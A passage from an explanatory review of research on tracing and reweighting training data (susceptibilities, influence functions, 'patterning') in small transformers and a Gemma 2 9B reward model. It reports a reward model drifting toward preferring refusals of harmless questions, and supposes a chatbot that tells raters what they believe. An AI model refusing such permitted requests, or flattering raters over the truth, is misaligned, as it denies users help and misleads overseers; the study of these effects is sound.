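The theory also makes a fairly weak prediction, that influence can change sign and may peak. It doesn't specify for which examples or when, so a smooth curve would not have refuted it. In the linear network, the formula did specify the curves. The test on the public Pythia checkpoints compared the peak with a transition whose timing was already known.

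They predicted more specifically that giving extra weight to the loss on induction tokens should help most when the BIF among those tokens is strongly negative. To test this, they trained a transformer with 3 million parameters several times, from the same starting point and with the data in the same order. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for a different 500-step period.

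Without intervention, induction heads formed around step 7,000. Extra weight before step 1,500 delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming, while extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 had little effect on when they formed. Extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. These results agree with the prediction. They are the study's best evidence that the timing of data matters, since only the timing differed between these runs.

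These results are weaker evidence for the BIF itself. The control run had no extra weight on any tokens, so the experiment does not show how much of the early harm was specific to induction tokens. The experiment also used only one set of starting weights, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with others. And the ordinary run's induction score might have been an equally good guide to when to intervene.

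A similar experiment in the linear network provides even less evidence about lasting effects. Lee and colleagues removed the dog for 100 epochs at different times and found the largest effects when the BIF peaked. But they added up the difference in loss only during those 100 epochs, so their measure could not distinguish a temporary effect from a permanent one.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, provide evidence from researchers outside the Timaeus circle. They used a classical influence function based on EK-FAC to find the training sequences that most affected particular attention heads in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. The most influential sequences for induction heads were highly repetitive, often LaTeX or XML. The team then retrained the models, removing or duplicating these sequences (at most 10% of the data) while the heads were forming.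 Removing them delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same with random sequences had almost no effect.

In both cases, the heads eventually reached similar scores, so the selected data affected when the heads formed but were not necessary for them to form. Chen et al. conclude that the circuit's eventual formation depends on the data as a whole. An attribution that correctly identifies which data speed up a structure's formation may therefore be a poor guide to preventing it.

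Influence scores have been less useful for behaviour closer to values. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models and tried to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. The researchers used classical influence scores to select fine-tuning examples, then doubled the weight of those examples or deleted them. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

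The same happened with refusals of harmful requests, which Luo and colleagues tested in only one model. Doubling the weight of examples that should have weakened refusal raised the score on one safety benchmark from 0.841 to 0.863, and deleting them lowered it to 0.825. These differences are small and could be noise, but they give no sign of the predicted effect. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples had much larger effects, so the scores used to select them had found relevant examples, even though they did not predict the effect of reweighting. One possible reason is that Luo and colleagues used a single score for each example, while its influence may have changed during fine-tuning. They did not test this by reweighting the examples at different stages.

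## Retraining small models on data chosen by susceptibility

Susceptibilities and influence functions estimate how a given change in the training data would affect a model. Wang and Murfet reverse this calculation in a method they call patterning. They start with a desired change in the model, calculate which change in the data should produce it, and test the answer by training new models on the changed data.

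### Inverting the response matrix

For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor,

dμ = χ · dh.

Here dh lists the changes in the weights of the training examples, dμ lists the resulting changes in the observables, and χ is the response matrix, with one row per observable and one column per example. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different reweightings have the same effect. The pseudo-inverse of the matrix, χ⁺, picks the reweighting with the smallest sum of squared changes:

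dh = χ⁺ · dμ.

In the earlier table of two heads, the first head's susceptibilities for tokens A, B and C were −2, −4 and 6, and the second head's were −1, −2 and 3. Suppose we want to raise the first head's observable by 2 and the second's by 1. Raising the weight of C by 0.33 would be enough. The pseudo-inverse instead lowers the weight of A by 0.07 and B by 0.14 and raises C by 0.21, which has the same effect with a smaller sum of squared changes.

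Some targets cannot be reached exactly, because the first head always responds twice as strongly as the second, so no reweighting can change one head alone. If the target is to raise the first by 1 and leave the second unchanged, the pseudo-inverse gives the closest possible result, a rise of 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. If the target is to raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 2, the pseudo-inverse gives no change, because any change that reweighting can produce would move the pair further from the target.

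Other targets are possible in principle but need very large changes. The singular value decomposition gives each term of the matrix a strength s, and the pseudo-inverse divides by it. Producing one unit of effect requires a data change of 0.1 if s is 10, and a change of 10 if s is 0.1. A first-order formula is unreliable for such a large change, and a weak term may be only sampling error. For example, if an error changes the second head's value for token A from −1 to −1.1, the impossible target above appears possible, and the pseudo-inverse solution raises the weight of A by 25.

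Elliott and Murfet warn that even a good estimate of a matrix may give a poor estimate of its pseudo-inverse. They propose dividing by s + k/s instead of s, where k is a positive constant. With k = 1, the recommended change for A falls from 25 to about 0.2, while the answer for the first target hardly changes. Wang and colleagues, who later applied patterning to a reward model with nine billion weights, repeat the warning but use the plain pseudo-inverse.

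The equation also describes the posterior around one trained checkpoint, whereas patterning trains a new model from random weights. A reweighting that would strengthen a structure in a finished model might not make it form sooner in a new one, and only retraining can test whether it does.

### Speeding up and suppressing the induction circuit

The first experiment used the two-layer language model in which Baker and colleagues had found a link between induction tokens and the induction circuit. That link is the second principal component of the response matrix. When the target is a single term of the matrix, the best reweighting is proportional to that term's token values, so Wang and Murfet could set each token's weight directly from its value on the second component.

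Tokens with values below −2, which were mostly induction tokens, received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss, depending on the run. Tokens with values above 0 kept a weight of 1. Between these limits the weight changed linearly, so a token with a value of −1 had a weight of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2.5. Tokens with a weight of 0 still appeared in the text, but the model's errors on them had no effect on training.

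Wang and Murfet trained four models at each setting for up to about 20,000 steps. They tracked the circuit with the prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The last column of the table gives the second component's share of the variance in susceptibilities, which they measured in one model per setting.

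| Weight | Prefix-matching scores | Number of induction heads | Second component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stayed low | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Rose at the usual time | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Rose earlier and ended higher | Increased with the weight | 2.88% |
| 4 | Rose earlier and ended higher | Often three | 2.16% |

The scores for previous-token heads, which supply the first half of the circuit, followed a similar pattern. So the reweighting changed when the circuit formed, how strong it became and how many heads took part. The second component's share was much lower when the weight was 0, but it did not grow with the extra weight.

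The models with a weight of 0 might have formed the circuit later if training had continued. In the original model, the stage in which the circuit formed ended at step 17,000, so in a run of 20,000 steps, a delay of a few thousand would look like complete prevention. Chen, Luo and Pan removed a smaller amount of repetitive text for a limited period and found that the heads eventually caught up.

The intervention affected more than the circuit. With a weight of 0, the heads' responses to induction tokens were about a tenth of their usual size, but their responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. On the original data, the model with a weight of 1 had the lowest loss and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest.

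These results match the prediction, but the same prediction is easy to make without the equation. If training ignores errors on repeated phrases, the circuit that continues them should develop poorly. A stricter test would check whether susceptibilities choose better tokens than a simple rule, such as the one Baker and colleagues already had, which picks out tokens that complete a repeated pair. Wang and Murfet did not train models on tokens chosen by this rule, or on random tokens with the same total weight. The rule takes almost no compute to apply, while calculating the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

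The target was also less precise than the equation implies. The component used to set the weights came from an analysis of both layers together, and it separates the layers more clearly than it separates the circuit from the other heads. When induction tokens gain weight, the equation also requires lower weights for tokens at the opposite end of the component, but those weights stayed at 1. The experiment therefore supports the choice of tokens more than the exact solution of the equation.

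In Lee and colleagues' experiment, extra weight on induction tokens delayed the circuit's formation early in training and sped it up only later. Yet when Wang and Murfet applied the extra weight from the start, the circuit still formed early. The later benefit may have outweighed the early harm. If so, a schedule that changed the weighting during training might work better. Wang and Murfet plan to develop such a schedule but have so far tested only weightings fixed in advance.

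### Changing the data by hand

In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet chose the data changes by hand rather than by inverting a matrix. In the first, they replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space. Long runs of spaces had previously formed a protrusion in the map of susceptibilities, called the spacing fin. After the change, the fin no longer formed, and its tokens spread out towards one end of the map.

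They then tried to create a similar structure. They replaced each closing curly bracket in the text, with a probability of one half, with a run of up to 50 such brackets. The new model had almost the same loss on the original text as the original model, and its map had a second fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets.

These experiments confirm that the maps reflect patterns in the training data. They also show how much a person can achieve by looking at the map and editing the text, which makes it more important to compare the other experiments with ones that use hand-picked data.

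### Two rules that fit the same brackets

The bracket task is a harder test because the training data do not determine which of two rules a model should learn. Wang and Murfet took the task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). A small transformer receives a string with an even number of brackets, up to 40, and labels it true or false. The Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. The Nested rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one.

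The training set contains 100,000 properly nested strings, labelled true, and 100,000 strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, labelled false. The strings on which the two rules disagree are kept out of training and used as the out-of-distribution test. All of them should be labelled false, so a model that follows Nested scores an accuracy near 1 on this test, and one that follows Equal-Count scores near 0.

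Because of internal model selection, patterning should aim to raise the LLC of the unwanted rule relative to that of the wanted one. The response matrix has one row for each rule and one column for each string. A positive entry means that giving the string more weight raises the average loss around that solution, which Wang and Murfet interpret as a higher LLC. If the goal is to obtain Nested, and the squares of the entries add up to the same total in both rows, the pseudo-inverse changes each string's weight in proportion to

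χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested).

Wang and Murfet call this difference the susceptibility gap. A developer who wants Nested should give more weight to a string with a value of 0.5 for Equal-Count and 0.2 for Nested, while one who wants Equal-Count should give it less.

To find useful strings, Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 existing models. They averaged each string's susceptibilities over the three models with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy and over the three with the lowest, then looked at the strings with the largest differences between the two averages in each direction.

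The strings that seemed hardest for Nested were often properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `((()))))`. Wang and Murfet call these "almost nested" and expected them to favour Equal-Count. At the other extreme, the true strings with the largest gaps had no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet used false strings with gaps nearly as large. In these "almost equal" strings, the opening and closing bracket counts differ by two, and the path spends at least as long below zero as above it, as in `))()`. They expected these strings to favour Nested.

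They then wrote programs to generate more strings of each type and used these to replace randomly chosen false strings in the original set. They trained 100 models on each dataset, one for each combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten orders of the data.

| Training data | False strings removed | Strings added | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
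| Almost nested | 36,600 | 18,300, two copies of each | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | 67,100 | 19,000, four copies of each | 0.497 |

On the original data, most models learned Equal-Count but some learned Nested. With the almost nested strings added, all 100 learned Equal-Count. With the almost equal strings added, more models learned Nested than on the original data. Both shifts were as intended, even though the two rules give every added string the same label.

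The first shift is far too large to be due to chance, but the second is less certain. If the 100 models were independent, the standard error of the difference between 0.310 and 0.497 would be at most 0.07, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the models share ten sets of starting weights, so the real uncertainty could be considerably larger.

Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in strength to rarity. Among 100,000 random strings, only about 500 are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal, so adding almost nested strings changes the data more.

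### The prediction that failed

To check whether the new data changed the LLCs as intended, Wang and Murfet also estimated the LLC of 15 of the existing models on all three datasets. With the almost nested strings, the LLC rose substantially in models that followed Nested and hardly changed in those that followed Equal-Count, as predicted.

The almost equal strings were meant to make Equal-Count more complex and so raise its LLC. Instead, the LLC fell in all the models, and it fell most in those that followed Nested. The difference in LLC between the two rules still moved in favour of Nested, which is consistent with the retraining result, but it did so because the data had made Nested simpler.

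Wang and Murfet suggest that the first-order approximation may have failed because the data changed too much. The added strings make up about 18% of the almost nested dataset and 36% of the almost equal one. In the one-weight example used earlier to introduce susceptibilities, changes of these sizes would make the first-order formula overstate the effect by about 37% and 73%, but it would still predict the right direction. A network may respond less regularly than this example does, so a large change could reverse the sign, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

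Another explanation, which would apply even to small changes, is that the selection used only the difference between two susceptibilities. A string with susceptibilities of 0.5 for Equal-Count and 0 for Nested has the same gap as one with 0 for Equal-Count and −0.5 for Nested. Giving the first string more weight should make Equal-Count more complex, while giving the second more weight should make Nested simpler. Selecting by the gap doesn't distinguish these cases, and the measured LLCs look more like the second.

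The other explanation is that the susceptibility tracks the average loss on the original data, while the new LLC estimates used the loss on the new data. In the one-weight example, that average loss fell while the LLC stayed the same, so even a perfectly accurate susceptibility can give the wrong prediction for the LLC.

One could test the first explanation by replacing 1%, 5% and 20% of the strings and estimating the LLC each time. If the LLC of Equal-Count rose for the smallest change and fell for the largest, the error would come from the first-order approximation. If the LLC fell every time, the cause would more likely be the selection rule or the difference between the losses.

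### Prediction and search

The result is more encouraging if one treats susceptibilities as a way to search for useful data. Out of 1,024 strings, they pointed to a rare type that eliminated one of the two rules in 100 training runs. A search method doesn't need to be right about the mechanism if a later test shows which of its suggestions work. Wang and colleagues take a similar view in their reward model work, where the changes they prescribed in the observables were about as large as the observables themselves. They say the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an experimental finding.

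Prediction would be more valuable because a developer could rely on it where no later test exists. To allow this, the theory would have to correctly predict how the data change the LLCs, how the LLCs change the posterior, and which solution SGD then finds. It failed at the first step with the almost equal strings, and there is also a problem at the last step. With equal losses and 200,000 strings, an LLC difference of 1 contributes a factor of 200,000 to the posterior odds, so almost every model should learn the same rule. Training on the original data instead gave a mixture. The LLCs may have correctly indicated which way the mixture would shift, but they did not predict its proportions.

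### Which comparisons are missing

As controls, both experiments include an unmodified baseline and push the outcome in two opposite directions. A general effect of disturbing the data, such as less varied false strings, would be unlikely to favour Equal-Count in one dataset and Nested in the other, but it could have made one of the shifts larger or smaller. A useful further control would replace the same number of false strings with extra copies of randomly chosen ones.

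Neither experiment compares susceptibilities with a way of choosing data that takes less compute. Hitchcock and colleagues made a partial comparison in their grid experiment. The closest alternative, the agreement between gradients, ranked the grids consistently but changed sign twice while the model was learning about paths. Similar comparisons for the bracket task could use the strings with the highest loss partway through training, or those whose gradients differ most between models that follow the two rules.

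A person who knows both rules might also have chosen the bracket strings by hand. Every string has even length, so unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets must differ by at least two. Both new types differ by exactly two, so a model that counts must count exactly to reject them. In an almost equal string, the path spends a long time below zero, so a model can also reject it by checking for that, as Nested does. In an almost nested string, the path goes below zero only at the end, so this check is of little help until then. This account could explain both shifts without the LLC, though it is easier to construct after seeing the results. Asking people to choose strings before they know the results would be a fairer test.

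### How far the comparison with values goes

Different values, like the two bracket rules, can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and are right about every question used in training. A chatbot that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to say what the raters believe would give the same answers and get the same ratings. They would differ only on questions where the raters are wrong. In the bracket experiment, the choice of data affected which of the two rules the models learned, even though every training example fit both. No other experiment at this scale comes closer to choosing between values that training behaviour can't distinguish.

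But Wang and Murfet knew both rules, so they could write test strings that the rules classify differently. They needed this test before they could choose any data, because they used it to sort the existing models into those that followed Nested and those that followed Equal-Count. They emphasise that the intervention uses only strings that both rules classify identically. This is true of the strings they added, but the procedure for finding those strings depended on the test. A developer would have neither the test nor the two groups of models for a value that nobody has identified.

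Outside such a task, two solutions are also unlikely to have exactly equal losses. Two sets of values in a language model would probably fit the training data slightly differently, and with enough data a tiny difference in fit matters more than a difference in complexity. With a billion examples, a loss difference of 0.000001 per example changes the free energy by 1,000, while an LLC difference of 10 changes it by about 207. Raising the LLC of the unwanted solution might then not be enough, and patterning would have to change how well each solution fits the data.

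A bracket rule is also much narrower than a value. It determines one label for one kind of input, while a value affects a model's preferences across many kinds of situations. Reweighting the training data might discourage an unwanted aim in one setting but leave it intact in others.

Wang and Murfet propose using patterning to make unwanted solutions more complex, or to impose constraints such as "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". They acknowledge that it is hard to specify which structures are desirable, and that the connection between their observables and safety needs further study. The deception constraint illustrates both difficulties, since someone would first have to collect text containing the relevant patterns. A weak response to that text could mean that the model had not learned to deceive, that the text was unsuitable, or that the observable missed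 the structure responsible for deception.

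## Reweighting preference data for a reward model

The networks in the induction and bracket experiments had at most a few million weights, and the researchers knew which structure they wanted to change. Wang and colleagues then applied patterning to a reward model with nine billion weights. They tried to weaken the model's unintended bias towards long and heavily formatted answers.

### How training produces a preference for length

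Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to an answer y to a prompt x. Each training example is a preference pair, with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for analysing paired comparisons, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

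The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. It is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

This loss can produce a length bias even when training works as designed. Suppose that, among pairs the model can't otherwise tell apart, people chose the longer answer 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the longer answer a 60% probability, so the longer answer must score log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. In later comparisons, a longer answer will beat a better, shorter one whenever the difference in quality raises the shorter answer's score by less than 0.41.

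*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) gives an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model scored a correct answer 4.48 and a copy with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement" 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a much larger change than the error had caused.

A preference for longer answers is a convenient example of a wrongly learned preference because researchers can change an answer's length without changing its correctness. But this preference isn't always wrong, since people often want more detail.

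### Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons

RM-Bench is a set of 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer has a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three Easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In the three Normal ones, the styles match, and in the three Hard ones, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

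Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer c higher than the incorrect one for content, and adds a bonus of b for the richer style. It is right on an Easy comparison if c + b is positive, on a Normal one if c is positive, and on a Hard one if c − b is positive. A model that ignored style would therefore have about the same accuracy on all three splits, while one that judged only by style would have 100% accuracy on Easy and 0% on Hard.

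Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model from Google, as a reward model on the Skywork collection of preference pairs. The model scored 87.6% on Easy comparisons, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where it did worse than guessing.

### Choosing the weights

The first experiment used three observables, the average Bradley–Terry losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. The researchers sampled parameters near those of the trained reward model and estimated how each observable would change with extra weight on each of 74,508 training pairs. They had removed another 2,504 pairs because truncated prompts had made the chosen and rejected answers identical.

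They then set a target of raising the loss on Easy and lowering the losses on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They used the pseudo-inverse of the response matrix to convert this target into a weight for every pair. The weights averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56.

About 5% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the absolute value of the weight, so the new model learned the opposite of about 3,900 recorded preferences. They call the swap a heuristic. It makes each pair's gradient e^f times as large as the equation gives, where f is the current reward of the originally chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If f is 2, the gradient is about seven times as large.

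A second experiment used fifteen observables, one for each split in each of five categories (chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests and harmless requests). The target for every category was an increase in loss on Easy and an equal decrease on Hard. This time 18% of the pairs had their labels swapped.

For each set of weights, the researchers retrained the reward model from Gemma 2 9B Instruct with five random seeds. The table gives average accuracy in percent. RewardBench 2 is a benchmark with its own prompts and answers.

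| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| From three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| From fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The gains on Hard, 14.2 and 10.2 points, each have a standard error of 1.2, so differences between retraining runs can't explain them. But the five seeds don't account for errors in the susceptibilities, because every run used weights calculated from the same trained model.

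With three observables, overall accuracy hardly changed because the gain on Hard and the loss on Easy cancelled out. Accuracy on Normal, the cleanest measure of how well the model judges content, fell slightly.

### Tracing a side effect to its training pairs

The first set of weights greatly reduced accuracy in one category, harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct answer to these questions is to help, not refuse. On the Easy comparisons in this category, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

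A helpful answer is usually much longer than a refusal, so weights that penalise length could teach the model to prefer refusals. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. They found 2,112, nearly all from a safety dataset called WildGuard. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% of them had swapped labels.

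Length accounted for about 60% of this reduction, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56. The rest was specific to refusals.

To test the explanation, the researchers reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1, left the other weights unchanged and retrained with five seeds. Easy accuracy on the harmless questions rose to 83.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly larger than before, and the score on RewardBench 2 stayed at 76.0%.

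This result is the closest anyone has come with these tools to identifying the data behind a value-relevant trait. The trait is whether to help with harmless but alarming questions, which is a small matter of values. Fewer than 3% of the training pairs accounted for most of the change in how the reward model judged such help. The evidence is causal because the researchers changed the weights of those pairs and retrained the model.

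The experiment still lacks a control that resets the weights of 2,112 other pairs with equally long chosen answers. The researchers also found the relevant pairs by thinking about the failed questions and searching for similar ones. The weights supported their guess, but someone might have made it without using susceptibilities. The test also explains a side effect of the reweighting but does not identify the pairs that had made the original model favour long answers.

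The evidence for the original bias comes from comparing two sources in the Skywork collection. The first, magpie_ultra, supplies 30% of the pairs. An instruction-tuned model wrote its chosen answers, and a less polished base model wrote the rejected ones, which often contain stray formatting markers. The second, offsetbias, supplies 11% of the pairs, and its creators designed it to counter style biases.

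A susceptibility should average zero over all training pairs, but the estimates have an offset because the researchers calculated losses on small batches. With this offset subtracted, the averages for magpie_ultra point towards lower loss on Easy and higher loss on Hard, and those for offsetbias point the other way, in all five categories. So the method correctly identified the data made to reduce the bias, and it suggests that magpie_ultra strengthens that bias. Nobody has tested the effect of magpie_ultra by retraining with only its weight changed.

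### How independent is the evaluation?

Wang and colleagues used the same RM-Bench comparisons to define the observables and to measure the result. The reward model never trained on these comparisons, but the weight of every training pair depended on how its loss varied together with the losses on the test questions. They also chose the target and strength of the reweighting after a search using RM-Bench scores. Calculating the weights from half the prompts and testing on the other half would have shown how much of the gain carries over to new questions.

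RewardBench 2 is a better check, but the researchers also consulted it when choosing the targets, so they call it a validation set. With the more detailed target of fifteen observables, overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points on RM-Bench but fell by 4.3 on RewardBench 2. The weights may have become fitted to the particular questions in RM-Bench, and the much larger number of swapped labels could also have contributed.

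A gentler version of the three-observable target did better on this check. It raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.2, well within the margin of error. But in a single run it still lost 25 points on the Easy comparisons for harmless questions.

### Would a simpler method do as well?

The most obvious alternative is to reweight the pairs by length alone. Wang and colleagues tried one such rule in a single run. The model now favoured short answers, and its accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy and rose to 72.0% on Hard. Its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points.

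This rule was much stronger than patterning, however. It gave pairs within one standard deviation of the average length difference weights from about −1.5 to 3.4, and left all other pairs at 1. The researchers tuned patterning's strength but not this rule's, and they acknowledge that a different strength might give a better tradeoff. The comparison shows that one crude rule overshoots, but it can't establish that patterning beats a well-chosen rule based on length.

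They did not try length-balanced sampling, which draws similar numbers of pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where the rejected answer is longer. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combined this method with an explicit length penalty. Earlier work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reported that balancing the data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

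Some evidence suggests that patterning uses more than length. Length differences account for only about 5% of the variation in the first set of weights and almost none in the second. But weights can vary for reasons that don't improve the model, so this doesn't show which method works better.

Wang and colleagues also did not compare their method with ordinary influence functions, which other researchers had already used to select preference data. Gradient similarity would be an even simpler baseline, and it is especially relevant given the sampler settings they used, nβ = 300 and a localization strength of γ = 50,000. With these values, the loss constrains a direction as strongly as the pull towards the checkpoint does only if the curvature in that direction is about 167. In flatter directions, the draws are close to plain noise around the trained weights, so the main term in the covariance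 of two losses is proportional to the dot product of their gradients, which gradient similarity measures.

The strong pull probably kept the draws closer to the checkpoint than the Pythia-1B draws that Ji and colleagues criticised. But because the pull was strong, gradient similarity might have produced similar weights with far less compute. Kreer and colleagues found gradient similarity more accurate than the Bayesian influence function when they fine-tuned a small language model.

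### Comparison with SteerRM

Wang and colleagues compare their results with *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which changes the reward model's internal signals. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to Markdown. Sun, Yu and colleagues generated 500 answers, each with and without Markdown, and selected the ten features whose activity differed most strongly and consistently between the two versions. They then set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. The method requires no retraining, whereas calculating the susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

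SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, with a maximum gain of 10.3. When Sun and colleagues selected the features from RM-Bench's own answers, one model gained 13.2 points. Wang and colleagues call this SteerRM's strongest result and consider their own gain of 14.2 points comparable.

SteerRM also produced larger gains. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in one reward model and suppressed them in five others. In one of these, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and overall accuracy by 0.6. In another, Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, but overall accuracy fell by 6.5.

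None of these tests used Gemma 2 9B, so differences of a few points between the methods mean little. The reward models also differed in training data and starting accuracy. SteerRM was designed to suppress Markdown, while patterning targeted both Markdown and length. The results support the claim that patterning is competitive on Hard accuracy, but it uses much more compute.

Collecting more data has worked far better than either method. Wang and colleagues cite a reward model with eight billion weights that scored 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard after training on 26 million curated pairs. Patterning is meant for cases where developers can't collect that much new data.

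### Did the bias disappear?

A reward model can have high accuracy on Hard and still use style. Sun and colleagues showed this by subtracting the average difference between the internal signals for formatted and plain answers. In one reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, while Easy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% and Normal from 74.9% to 54.0%. The model then penalised the richer style and could barely judge content.

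A model that stops relying on style must lose some accuracy on Easy, because part of its earlier success came from that shortcut. In the simple formula, removing the bonus b makes the Easy and Hard scores equal to the Normal score. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy therefore indicates how much style still matters on average. The table gives this difference in percentage points for each category.

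| Category | Equal weights | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 46.5 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| Harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.6 |
| Harmless requests | 21.4 | −36.9 | 9.9 |

The first set of weights closed the gap in chat, left it unchanged in code and reversed it for harmless requests. Training seems more likely to have added a new pressure towards short answers than to have removed a single mechanism that rewards length everywhere, since removing that mechanism should have shrunk the gap in every category. The new pressure would have balanced the old bias in chat and outweighed it where helpful answers compete with short refusals.

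Even in chat, the gap between Easy and Hard may have closed partly because opposite effects of style cancel out on average. After reweighting, accuracy was 65.5% on Easy, 65.9% on Hard and 74.3% on Normal. If style no longer had any effect, all three should be close to 74%. The lower scores on Easy and Hard suggest that style still changes individual judgements, sometimes in favour of the richer answer and sometimes against it. Alternatively, short versions may leave out details that help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

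The model could also have kept its preference for formatting while losing its preference for length, since each split mixes the two. This is plausible because, among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no correlation with lists, headings or other formatting. Reporting accuracy separately for each of the nine style combinations would help distinguish these possibilities.

The fifteen-observable weights reduced the gap in every category without reversing it, which is closer to what removing the bias should do. Large gaps remained in chat, code and mathematics. In code, the model scored only 52% even when the styles matched, so it had learned little about correctness that it could use in place of style.

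Wang and colleagues did not train a chatbot with either reweighted reward model, so it is unknown whether doing so would make a chatbot's answers shorter or more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced chatbots with less style bias, but they compared only four.

### The same weights in other models

The researchers also used the data weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models, without calculating new susceptibilities. This table shows the percentage-point changes from training with equal weights when the three-observable weights were used, averaged over five seeds.

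| Model | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

Within the Gemma family, the effect on Hard was about as large as in the original model, so developers might calculate weights once and use them for a larger model. The transfer to Llama was much weaker, and the gain of 2.8 points (standard error 1.6) could be due to chance.

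Wang and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that the weights reflect something about the data and not only about one model. The Gemma results support this. But all the models trained on the same pairs, so if the weights mainly reflected which pairs encourage style bias in any reward model, they should have worked nearly as well for Llama. The weights seem to depend partly on something the Gemma models share, perhaps from their earlier training.

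The experiment shows that changing the preference data can weaken the bias toward long answers, but it doesn't show how much of the bias those data created. Gemma 2 9B Instruct may already have preferred long answers after pretraining and instruction tuning, before it saw any Skywork pairs.

The study also does not show when the bias formed. Wang and colleagues calculated susceptibilities only for the finished reward model and did not track the bias or the LLC during training. The preference for length could have appeared in the first few hundred steps, grown steadily until the end, or existed before training on preference pairs began.

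## Dating and tracing a value: what a study would need

The reward-model experiment connected one value-relevant trait to particular training data, but only in a finished model. Nobody has yet used the LLC or susceptibilities to find when a language model acquired a value. Researchers using other methods have studied when values appear and which data affect them. Their results suggest where in training to look and what a geometric study would have to improve on.

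### Values during post-training

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text in pretraining. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, and then preference optimisation, which trains it on comparisons between answers.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during these later stages. It used 550 questions that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, with 50 on each of 11 topics. The model answered each question five times at every checkpoint, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The study treated the average of these probabilities as the model's value on that topic.

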